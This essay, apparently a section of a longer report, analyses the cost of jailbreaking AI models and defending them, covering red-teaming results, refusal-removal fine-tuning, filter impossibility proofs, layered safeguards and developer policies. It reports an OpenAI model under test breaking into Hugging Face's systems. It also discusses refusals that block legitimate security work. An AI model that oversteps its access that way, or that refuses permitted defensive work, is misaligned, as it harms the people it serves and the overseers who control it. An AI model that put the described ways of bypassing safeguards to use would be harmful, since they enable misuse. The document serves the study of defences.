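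The total of 3,700 hours includes the time of hundreds of people who never succeeded, so it doesn't show how long a universal jailbreak takes to find. The average participant spent about 11 hours. AISI's figure of seven hours is the time of one expert who did succeed. The $15,000 reward could also have gone unclaimed even if a jailbreak costs less than that, because someone who values an hour at $50 and sees a 10% chance of winning would give up after 30 hours, or $1,500 of work.

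*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. It runs a check that needs little computing power on all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more demanding one. In 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody found a jailbreak that produced detailed answers to all eight target questions, although the testers found one serious weakness. The share of real users' requests that the system refused fell to 0.05%, and the extra computing power it needed fell to about 1%.

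The defender's savings are easier to measure than the gain in security. For a company that handles a million requests a day and spends $100 million a year on computing, the first version would have added 3,800 refusals a day and $23.7 million a year in computing costs. The second would add about 500 refusals and $1 million. A company with little to lose from misuse may still skip the safeguards, but the expense is now a much weaker excuse. Whether the new version costs attackers more is less certain, because the testers spent fewer hours on it and a search like theirs can't prove that no attack exists.

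### Is a jailbroken answer worth having?

The price of a jailbreak doesn't measure what the misuser gains from it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, has proposed a rating system for jailbreaks similar to the one security engineers use for software flaws. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the system would grade a jailbreak by how much capability the attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak applies, and how easy it is to use.

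A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse, which Nikolić, Sun and colleagues called the jailbreak tax in a 2025 paper of that name. The quality of bomb instructions is hard to check, so they trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and then jailbroke the models. All the jailbreaks they tried got past the refusals in mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

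Even a small jailbreak tax can matter in a long task. Suppose a model normally gets each step of a ten-step task right 90% of the time, and the attacker can't recognize its mistakes. The model then gets all ten steps right 35% of the time. If a jailbreak lowers its accuracy on each step to 81%, its chance of getting all ten right falls to 12%. In the break-even condition, the tax reduces the attacker's chance of success without making the jailbreak more expensive to find.

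*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), found that the jailbreak tax shrinks as models become more capable. Timm and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on it for safety.

The tax also affects how to compare the measurements. FAR.AI checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct, so a cheap jailbreak of Grok or Gemini could still produce bad advice. AISI looks for jailbreaks whose answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. AISI's figures in hours are therefore closer to the time an attacker needs to get the model's full ability.

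### Models that anyone can download

Anyone who runs their own copy of an open-weight model can switch off any separate filters and retrain the model not to refuse, and the developer can't block a jailbreak on that copy after discovering it. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that open-weight models are 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones, which matches the ratio between the 20 minutes and five hours in AISI's comparison.

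Retraining is cheap because the model already has the dangerous knowledge, and the attacker only has to train it to stop refusing. In *Badllama 3* (2024), Dmitrii Volkov removed the refusals from a model with 70 billion parameters in 30 minutes on a single GPU. Renting a GPU for that long costs a few dollars at most, while training such a model from scratch costs millions.

Attackers often don't need to retrain a model. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when they asked directly, and with up to 99.4% once they had bypassed its safeguards. An earlier FAR.AI test, *Security Stress Test* (2026), found that attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro. One public jailbreak written for the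 previous DeepSeek model still worked unchanged. In both cases, the model's refusals of direct requests showed almost nothing about how much effort it would take to bypass its safeguards.

Safeguards on closed models can therefore keep an ability from misusers only until an open-weight model has it too. In July 2026 AISI reported that leading open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Defenders can use this delay to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws.

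Developers of open-weight models can try to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge by removing certain material from its training data, instead of teaching it to withhold that knowledge. A misuser then has to teach the model the missing subject, which takes data and skill as well as computing power. AISI tested this on models that work with proteins and reported in October 2026 that it was effective and did little damage to other abilities. The protection did not necessarily survive further training, however, so its work factor depends on how easily a misuser can get the missing data.

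## Can a defense be made unbreakable?

The measured cost of a jailbreak may not hold for the next attacker, but some defenses come with guarantees. The one-time pad, for example, can't be broken with any amount of computing power, as long as its users follow the rules. The table lists four kinds of defense, from the strongest guarantee to the weakest.

| Defense | Guarantee | What it depends on |
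|---|---|---|
| One-time pad | No amount of computing reveals the message | A random key as long as the message, kept secret and used once |
| Modern cipher | Reading the message takes an impractical amount of computing | The absence of any shortcut much faster than trying every key |
| Formally verified software | The program has none of the flaws its specification rules out | A correct specification, and hardware that behaves as the proof assumes |
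| Locks, filters and trained refusals | None, only a record of attempts to defeat them | How good those attempts were |

### From proof to trial and error

Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that the one-time pad gives perfect secrecy. The sender shifts each letter of the message by a separate random number from 0 to 25, and the recipient uses the same numbers, called the key, to reverse the shifts. Suppose a spy intercepts the letters QXV. Exactly one key turns them into YES, one into NOT, and one into each of the other 17,574 three-letter combinations. All the keys are equally likely, so the spy learns only that the message has three letters, no matter how fast their computer is.

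The one-time pad is inconvenient because the two sides need a fresh random key as long as everything they will ever send, and a safe way to share it beforehand. Soviet agencies reused some of their pads in the 1940s, which let American codebreakers read parts of about 3,000 messages.

Modern ciphers use a short key that can protect a large amount of data. An attacker can in principle break such a cipher by trying every key, but a key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, which is about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for 128 bits. A billion machines that each try a trillion keys per second would take about 11 billion years to try them all, and on average would find the key in half that time.

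Each extra bit in an encryption key doubles the attacker's work, and the user hardly notices. Going from 128 to 256 bits in AES, the most common cipher, squares the number of possible keys but takes only about 40% more computing. Few other defenses let the defender make an attack so much harder with so little extra effort.

The calculation assumes that the attacker has no shortcut like the one Blaze described for locks on safes. Cryptographers trust a cipher mainly because many experts have spent years looking for a shortcut and failed.

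Formal verification can prove mathematically that a program has no flaws of certain kinds, so an attacker could search forever without finding such a flaw. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves exactly as its specification requires. But the proof covered only about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years, including the tools it required. It also assumed that the hardware works as described. Proofs about software usually leave out the side effects of how a processor runs programs, and in 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two ways to work out secret data from those side effects.

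Nobody can yet prove anything similar about a language model's refusals, partly because nobody can write the specification. In Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser asks how to define "bad" output, since human values seem to keep changing. Developers therefore have to rely on tests.

A strong guarantee for one part of a system doesn't secure the rest. In *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, Schneier (2026) argues, as he has since 2000, that cryptography doesn't solve most network security problems, such as viruses, identity theft and break-ins.

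### How guarantees wear out

The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. Its 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, and critics warned that year that a $20 million machine could try them all in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours. Computing had become cheap enough for the machine to find the key by trying possible values, without exploiting any flaw in the cipher.

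RSA lets strangers communicate securely over the internet. It relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but factoring the product to recover them is hard. Known factoring methods are much faster than trying every possible factor, so RSA keys have to be far longer than the keys of ordinary ciphers. *New RSA number factored* estimates that a 2,048-bit RSA key, the shortest now recommended, is about as hard to break as a 107-bit key for an ordinary cipher.

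The public record for factoring a number of this kind stood at 829 bits from February 2020. According to Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, Eric Lu broke the record on September 3, 2026, by factoring an 862-bit number. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) reports that Stephen Weis factored an 896-bit number sixteen days later with the help of the AI model Claude.

Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to GPUs. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, puts the effort at ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which would cost about $400,000 at $1.50 per GPU-hour. Better engineering therefore raised the record without a new factoring method. But Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, notes that 2,048-bit keys are still out of reach for ordinary computers. *New RSA number factored* estimates that breaking one would take roughly 10 billion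 times as much work as factoring the 862-bit number, and even a billion times the effort of Weis's run would be 30 billion GPU-years.

New mathematics is more dangerous because it can suddenly make an attack take much less work. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive government systems to replace their cryptography faster, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some systems now in use. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects reactions to the news. British officials saw "no immediate threat", while Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, two common cryptographic methods.

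Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. Both companies are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't yet calculate how far the work factor has fallen.

### Why designers add a margin

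Designers expect attacks to get cheaper, so they choose keys much stronger than today's attackers could break. If the price of computing halves every two years, for example, a secret that has to last 30 years needs 15 extra bits just to offset the falling price. Extra bits also protect against methods that shorten the search for a key but don't eliminate it. A search method that Lov Grover discovered in 1996 would let a large quantum computer find an *n*-bit key in about 2^(*n*/2) steps. That would reduce a 128-bit key to the strength of a 64-bit one, but a 256-bit key would still have 128 bits of strength.

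Encryption needs a larger margin than most defenses because the defender can't repair it afterward. A company can fix a flaw in its software, but it can't re-encrypt a message that a spy has already copied. The NSA warns in its advisory that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later.

No practical margin is enough if someone finds an efficient way to solve the underlying problem. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* describes Peter Shor's 1994 discovery that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently. No quantum computer can yet do this for real keys, but the discovery led cryptographers to develop post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematical problems.

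The replacements can have weaknesses too. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, examines a new quantum attack on some problems behind the US post-quantum standards. The attack is useless in practice and much slower than known attacks, since it would take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the smallest keys in those standards. But it shows that enlarging such schemes in a certain way would add much less security than cryptographers had believed.

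CIRG recommends continuing the move to the new standards and using the highest security level that each application can support. It also recommends hybrids, which combine schemes built on different mathematics, and systems in which one scheme can quickly replace another. Otto (2026) similarly argues in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that being able to switch algorithms matters more than trusting any single one. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to replace their cryptography over several years, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

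### A theorem about AI filters

A 2025 cryptography paper by Ball, Gluch and colleagues, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proves that an AI filter with much less computing power than the model it protects can't work for every possible model. Most filters have much less because developers have to run them on every request. Meta's Llama Guard 4 filter, for example, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models.

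The theorem compares two sources of prompts. One produces harmless prompts, and a useful filter has to let nearly all of these through. The other produces harmful prompts and takes about as long to run. For any harmless source with enough variety, there are some model and some harmful source for which both of these statements are true:

1. The harmful prompts get the model to produce harmful answers.
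2. No input filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

The filter's designers may query the model as much as they like while training the filter, but the filter can't access the model's parameters when in use. The proof also relies on a computational assumption, that time-lock puzzles exist. Anyone can make such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a set amount of computing, and using many computers at once doesn't speed this up. The best-known puzzle depends on the difficulty of factoring, although later ones use other mathematics.

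The theorem applies to some models, and nobody has shown that any commercial model is one of them. Ball and colleagues designed a model for the proof and acknowledge that its behavior may look contrived. But they argue that a regulator who can't see inside models would need a filter that works for all of them, and the theorem rules out such a filter. They also point out that artificial-looking weaknesses have led to real attacks, as in 2016, when someone stole over $60 million from a contract on the Ethereum blockchain.

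A company that filters its own model has an easier task than the regulator, because its filter has to work for only one model. That model might have no prompts of the kind in the theorem, or the company might train it not to respond to them. Quanta Magazine's title therefore overstates the proof, which shows that no weak filter works for every model, not that every model has prompts that get past every weak filter.

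The theorem doesn't cover several kinds of check, including a filter that is as powerful as the model and has access to the model's parameters. In the later version of their paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball and colleagues (2026) conclude that filtering requires both. A company that spends $100 million a year running its model might then have to spend about as much again on the filter. It would also need some reason to trust the filter, which would be as complex as the model.

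Developers can add less computing by relying on what the model does anyway. They can train the model itself to refuse, or attach a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input while it processes a prompt. The theorem does not show whether such checks work.

Developers can also filter the model's answers. Ball and colleagues accept that this is easy when harmful answers are easy to recognize, but they prove that when the harm is hard to recognize, an output filter can fail even if it has more computing power than the model. Their example is a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain kinds of client.

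Finally, a developer could run an expensive check on a random sample of requests. If the check reliably recognized misuse, checking 1% of requests would have about a 63% chance of catching someone who made 100 forbidden ones. Detection would come too late to stop many of the answers, but the developer could then close the misuser's account.

### When does a second layer help?

Developers usually combine several safeguards. If an attempt has to get past two of them, and they let through shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of attempts on their own, the share that gets past both is

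*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. Suppose each lets through 10%. If they fail independently, *ρ* is 0 and only 1% of attempts get past both, so an attacker needs about 100 attempts on average. If *ρ* is 0.5, 5.5% get through and the attacker needs about 18. If they always fail on the same attempts, the second safeguard adds nothing and the attacker needs 10.

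In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured how far this applies to language models. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, and adapted an automated attack to each one. They also tried 100 harmless requests chosen to resemble the harmful ones.

| Safeguard | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
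| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model that classifies prompts and answers | 3% | 26% |
| Majority vote over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 20% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 8% |
| Probe of a middle layer of the model | 73% | 26% |
| Filter for unusual tokens (pieces of text) | 74% | 8% |
| Probe of an early layer of the model | 75% | 15% |
| Instruction that encourages refusals | 75% | 39% |
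| All except the guard model | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

The guard model provided nearly all the protection. Adding the other six safeguards lowered the attack success rate from 3% to 2%, which could easily be chance, and more than tripled refusals of harmless requests.

If the other six safeguards failed independently, 14% of attacks would get past them all, but 57% did. Alotaibi and Ahmed found no evidence that particular pairs of safeguards shared a flaw. Most of the correlation between failures arose because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others, whichever safeguard was in place.

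Several safeguards also stopped very few attacks. When the researchers collected 800 prompts from the attacks, each of the two probes and two text filters let through at least 770. The middle-layer probe had blocked 89% of undisguised harmful requests, but it blocked none of the prompts that the attack had adapted to it. None of the four pairs of safeguards the researchers tested stopped more attacks than the better safeguard in the pair did alone.

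The guard model looked weaker against another kind of attack, in which an AI model rewrote its own prompts in response to failures. This attack succeeded 19% of the time with only a thirtieth of the first attack's search budget. A developer who had tested only the first attack would have overestimated the work factor.

Vicuna is much weaker than current models, and most of these safeguards had deliberately mild settings, so the exact figures won't apply to commercial systems. The closed models that resisted all of FAR.AI's jailbreaks also had layered defenses. A new layer helps if it stops attempts that the existing ones miss, which is more likely if it uses different information. For example, a check on who may open an account doesn't depend on the wording of a prompt, so an attacker who gets a prompt past a filter still has to pass the check.

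### What safeguards cost honest users

A longer encryption key adds almost no work for honest users, because they have the key and the attacker doesn't. Honest users of an AI model have no equivalent that distinguishes them from people who misuse it. A safeguard usually has to rely on the request itself, and a stricter one tends to refuse more honest requests.

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured these side effects for 11 defenses on six small open-weight models. The table gives some of the results for one model, Mistral-7B. The unsafe questions here were direct, not jailbreaks.

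| Defense | Unsafe questions answered | Ordinary questions refused | Correct in mathematics | Correct in law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 2% | 55% | 24% |
| Self-Defend: considers whether the request is safe | 1% | 68% | 1% | 23% |
| Llama Guard: checks the answer with another model | 26% | 2% | 55% | 9% |
| Perplexity check: blocks improbable text | 28% | 43% | 55% | 24% |
| SmoothLLM: runs several altered copies of the prompt | 28% | 4% | 44% | 24% |

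Self-Defend stopped nearly all the unsafe answers, but it also made the model almost useless. Llama Guard left mathematics alone and did serious damage in law. Zhang and colleagues suggest the perplexity check as a default for general assistants because it preserves accuracy. Their own figures are a strong argument against this, since the check refused more than 40% of ordinary questions on all six models and stopped few unsafe answers. (It may do better against jailbreaks that contain strings of gibberish.)

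Some defenses even made a model less safe. With retokenization, which breaks the prompt into different pieces, a DeepSeek model answered 33% of unsafe questions, up from 18%. Others were slow, such as SmoothLLM, which increased one model's response time and energy use by more than 400%.

Commercial developers can do much better than this, as Anthropic did with its second set of classifiers. But because misuse is rare, even a low rate of false refusals affects many people. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attempt at misuse. A safeguard that wrongly refuses 1% of honest requests then turns away about 100 of them for every attempt at misuse. At Anthropic's rate of 0.05%, it turns away about five. Strict filters that cover only biological weapons affect fewer people still, though they may make the model less helpful to biologists.

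## Against which misusers of AI is a costly safeguard enough?

A safeguard that costs $14,000 to defeat stops everyone who can't or won't pay $14,000. Whether that is enough depends on who is left and what they could do. The expected harm from misuse in a given year is

*H* = Σ *sᵢpᵢDᵢ*

where the sum covers everyone who might try to misuse the model. For each of them, *s* is the chance that they persist despite the safeguards, *p* is the chance that they then succeed, and *D* is the damage a success would do. A higher work factor mostly lowers *s*.

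### The same barrier against fraud and against weapons

The two prices in the following invented example are loosely based on Timm and colleagues' estimates for weakly and strongly protected models.

| | Petty fraudsters | Fraud gangs |
|---|---|---|
| Number who consider misusing the model each year | 10,000 | 20 |
| Share who persist if a jailbreak costs $60 | 50% | 100% |
| Share who persist if it costs $14,000 | 0.1% | 90% |
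| Chance of success | 20% | 50% |
| Damage per success | $2,000 | $40,000 |
| Yearly damage at $60 | $2,000,000 | $400,000 |
| Yearly damage at $14,000 | $4,000 | $360,000 |

Raising the price to $14,000 removes 4,990 of the 5,000 active petty fraudsters but only two of the 20 gangs, because a petty fraudster can expect to make about $400, while a gang can still expect $20,000. The total damage falls by 85%, from $2.4 million to $364,000 a year. Banks can refund the remaining victims, so a developer might reasonably call this enough.

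Now suppose that 400 individuals and two well-funded groups each year consider using the model to build a weapon that could kill 100,000 people. The price deters the same share of individuals as of petty fraudsters, and the same share of groups as of gangs. With the model's help, an individual who persists has a 0.01% chance of success, and a group that persists has a 0.2% chance. At $60, the chance of a successful attack in a given year is about 2.4%. At $14,000, it is about 0.36%, again 85% lower.

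Over 20 years, however, a 0.36% yearly risk adds up to a 7% chance of at least one attack, and no payment could make up for 100,000 deaths. To bring the 20-year risk down to 0.1%, the safeguards would have to cut the yearly risk by another factor of 70. A higher price would be a poor way to do this, because the two groups now account for 99% of the risk. If they have millions of dollars, they can pay $140,000 almost as easily as $14,000.

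Raising the attacker's cost may therefore be enough against people who want money and can do only limited damage, but safeguards against a group that wants to kill as many people as possible have to do more.

### Estimating the harm from a real model

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could estimate these quantities. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The hypothetical developer in the paper must show that an AI assistant adds less expected harm than some threshold, such as a certain number of deaths a year.

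The misusers in this case are novices, meaning individuals with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. (Some of them could afford a $14,000 jailbreak.) An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer measures how much longer the safeguards would make an attempt take:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask. Members of a red team try to get answers, and the developer records how many requests each person has completed after a given amount of time. It grades each answer by how useful it is compared with what the same model would give without safeguards.
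2. The developer doesn't actually ban the red team's accounts, because that would interrupt the search. It tells the testers when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty. A second red team works out how long the penalty should be by trying to open new accounts despite identity checks, and experts allow for illegal methods the testers can't use.
3. The developer adds this evasion time to the time the attempt would take anyway, and estimates how many novices would still persist.

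The expected harm per year is then

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts, *D* is the average damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long novices are willing to spend. Safeguards change *p*(*t*). A novice who needs *r* requests and could make *Q* a day without safeguards would finish in *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards, reaching the same chance of success takes *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, where *E*(*r*) is the evasion time.

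In an example with invented numbers, a novice needs 300 requests and can make ten a day, so the work takes 30 days and gives a 2% chance of success. Finding jailbreaks adds 36 days, and eight bans add three days each, which brings the total to 90 days. Each year 20 novices start an attempt, and a success would kill 1,000 people. If half of them would work for 30 days but only 5% would work for 90, the safeguards reduce expected deaths from 200 a year to 20. If novices would have caused five deaths a year without any AI, the protected assistant adds 15.

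The red team measures only the evasion time. Experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage, how long novices persist, and their chance of success without AI. Tests of the model's abilities help estimate a novice's chance of success with an unprotected model and the number of requests per day. The expected harm depends heavily on these guesses. If 15% of novices, rather than 5%, would persist for 90 days, the expected deaths in the example triple to 60, even though the red team's results are the same.

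Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They suggest cautious estimates, but warn that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. The model also treats the number of attempts as fixed, so it leaves out any new attempts prompted by a widely publicized jailbreak.

The estimate can go out of date quickly, because far more people look for jailbreaks after a model's release. The developer in the paper therefore keeps testing and commits to improving the safeguards or restricting access within a month if the forecast risk is about to pass the threshold. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak to check whether a month is fast enough. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because most novices still had a lot of work to do.

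A month would be far too slow if a jailbreak let someone do great damage within days, a problem Clymer and colleagues leave open. Their case covers only novices, but nearly all the remaining risk in the weapon example came from the well-funded groups.

### What makes a cost barrier weaker

A jailbreak that costs $14,000 to find costs only $14 a person if 1,000 people split the cost. In the fraud example, a gang that posted its jailbreak online could bring back the petty fraudsters, along with $2 million a year in damage.

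Timm and colleagues took most of their techniques from research papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers. They usually adapted a technique instead of copying it, because companies patch the exact prompts that circulate widely. A shared jailbreak may therefore stop working quickly, but the next person can still use the idea behind it to skip much of the search for one that works.

Some misusers also have plenty of money, or don't care how much they spend. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo built its own chemical plant before it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. A $14,000 bill would hardly have deterred it. A safeguard may still work against such a group if it takes up the group's time or exposes it to the police.

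Finally, a misuser can switch to another model, so the work factor for getting AI help with a task is that of whichever adequate model is easiest to misuse. Suppose a misuser has a 2% chance of success with the best model, 1.5% with an unprotected rival and 0.5% without AI. Even a perfect safeguard on the best model lowers the chance only to 1.5%. If the rival's developer protected its model just as well, the chance would fall to 0.5%.

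Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty*, a post for the security company Cisco Talos, that attackers often don't need a jailbreak because they can choose an open-weight model that rarely refuses. Bianco reports that state-sponsored hackers did this after AI companies banned them. Switching hinders an attacker only if the new model is worse at the task or harder to run, and leading open models have recently been only months behind closed ones in cyber abilities.

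### Detection, bans and patches

A developer that finds and blocks jailbreaks quickly makes misusers pay repeatedly to find new ones. If each jailbreak costs $14,000 and lasts 30 days, a 90-day project needs three, for $42,000. If each lasts one day, the project could need 90, for $1.26 million. The real increase would probably be smaller, because a misuser can often adapt the last jailbreak instead of starting over. A misuser who uses a jailbreak sparingly and tells nobody may also keep it for much longer.

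The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example updates its model and filters every 24 hours. It pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. It suspends accounts that make repeated suspicious requests, then issues a warning and a ban. A person reviews the worst cases and can report the user to the police. The risk of being reported may deter people who could easily afford another account.

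Refusals and monitoring also reinforce each other. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, a misuser would need about 12 on average to get an answer from Astra, compared with two or three for Sol, which gives OpenAI more chances to notice. Once OpenAI considers an account high-risk, the model refuses a wider range of its requests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company also retested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing rounds, which guards against old ones working again.

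AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that biological, chemical and cyber misuse is relatively low-stakes as long as the developer can withdraw the model, because small-scale misuse will probably come first and someone will notice it. This argument works well when applied to fraud, where thousands of small cases are likely to come before a very large one. It is weaker for weapons, because a careful group might give no sign of its work before the attack.

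### What if someone steals the model?

Bans and patches protect a model only while it runs on the developer's computers. Someone who steals its weights can use it like an open-weight model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train but less than half a cent per 750 words to run.

RAND sorts attacks into five classes by the attacker's money, skill, staff and existing access, and defines a security level (SL) for each class. According to *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, SL1 protects only against amateurs, SL3 against criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL5 against a state that has made the company a priority target.

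To decide what each level requires, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 methods of attack. They used the experts' views to score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. A defense is first required at the lowest level where attackers could feasibly use the method it blocks. For example, eight of the methods are probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states, so companies need defenses against them only at SL4 or SL5.

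RAND warns against estimating a state's costs from market prices. A way to break into the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has one can use it again for much less.

Others have since extended these levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out requirements for data centers at the top level. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) apply a similar scale to research ideas, which a spy can learn from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Protecting an idea from the most capable states might require isolated buildings, intensive background checks, and limits on travel and remote work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave companies to decide which ideas are worth protecting this way.

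### What the leading developers require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy on catastrophic misuse, and none of the three requires unbreakable safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, separates the company's own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations depend on what the model can do:

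- If it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, the developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Misusers should find it difficult to jailbreak the model reliably and keep doing so.
- If it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, even well-funded groups should be unlikely to jailbreak it reliably. Protecting the weights would probably require something close to SL4.

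Anthropic's own plan is less demanding. In both cases, the company promises filters at least as robust as its initial Constitutional Classifiers, and in the second the filters would cover more kinds of request. Anthropic expects to meet the industry recommendation in the first case but doesn't guarantee it, and it makes no such prediction for the second. A participant in Anthropic's 2025 public demonstration found a universal jailbreak for an early version of these filters, so filters that meet this standard may still be bypassed.

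OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company can argue that misusers won't be able to get dangerous help, that monitoring will stop them before harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or that only trustworthy people will have access. AI Lab Watch objects that the standard doesn't make clear how much assurance is enough.

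OpenAI has set a more specific requirement for Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cyber abilities. Its safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems, or from carrying out complete attacks on well-protected targets. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework.

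Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires the company to reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable level", with measures proportionate to the danger. A model with the most dangerous abilities also needs a safety case. The company plans to use such cases to show that the risk is "tolerably low", according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the policy for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

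Google DeepMind recommends security only somewhat above SL2 for models that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It reasons that the people who would benefit most from such a model are unlikely to be able to steal it. But a more capable thief could steal the weights and publish them, and those people could then download them.

These policies don't give a number for acceptable risk. A 1% yearly chance of a severe attack is a hundred times larger than a 0.01% chance, and a company could describe either as "acceptable". Clymer and colleagues' method at least requires the developer to choose a threshold, even if many of the estimates compared with that threshold are guesses.

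All three companies also take their rivals into account. Google DeepMind considers a release less risky if similar models with weaker safeguards are already public. OpenAI may lower its safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic says it can't commit to acting alone on its recommendations for the industry.

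Developers can reasonably consider displacement, but doing so can leave everyone worse off. Suppose two developers offer equally capable models, and the yearly chance of an attack is 2% unless both models have strong safeguards, in which case it is 0.5%. While one developer has weak safeguards, the other can't reduce the risk by strengthening its own. If each considers only the difference it can make alone, both may keep weak safeguards and the risk stays at 2%. A law or agreement covering both developers could solve this problem.

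### How strict should safeguards be?

The argument for stricter safeguards is strongest where a single success would be catastrophic. A developer has little experience to help it estimate how many groups would try, and it would bear only a small part of the harm if it guessed wrong. Safeguards must also get stronger as models improve. If a new model doubles a group's chance of building a weapon, the safeguards have to halve the chance that the group persists just to keep the expected harm the same.

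But stricter safeguards can do harm too. Bianco uses the term "safety penalty" for what happens when a model refuses legitimate security work. In July 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud-based model refused to help investigate, and switching to the open-weight GLM-5.2 delayed the company's response. Bianco points out that most organizations lack the expertise to switch so quickly.

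One incident doesn't show how often refusals slow defenders down, and Bianco works for a security company. But OpenAI also warned before Astra's release that the safeguards could interrupt defensive work, and it expected them to cause more friction at first than it ultimately intended.

The harm a safeguard prevents should be weighed against the harm its refusals cause. Suppose a filter prevents $2 million a year in losses from cyberattacks, but its refusals keep defenders from fixing flaws that then cost their customers $3 million a year. The filter does more harm than good, however expensive it is to jailbreak. Such a net loss is more likely in computer security, where defenders and attackers often need the same help, than with biological weapons, where a successful attack could be far worse.

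Developers can reduce the conflict by giving some users more access than others. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers, then to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters. Such access works a little like the key to a cipher, but it also gives misusers another way in. A misuser who can buy an approved researcher's password for $500 and use the account unnoticed doesn't need a jailbreak that costs $14,000.

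## Does the cost argument hold when the AI system itself might get around its safeguards?

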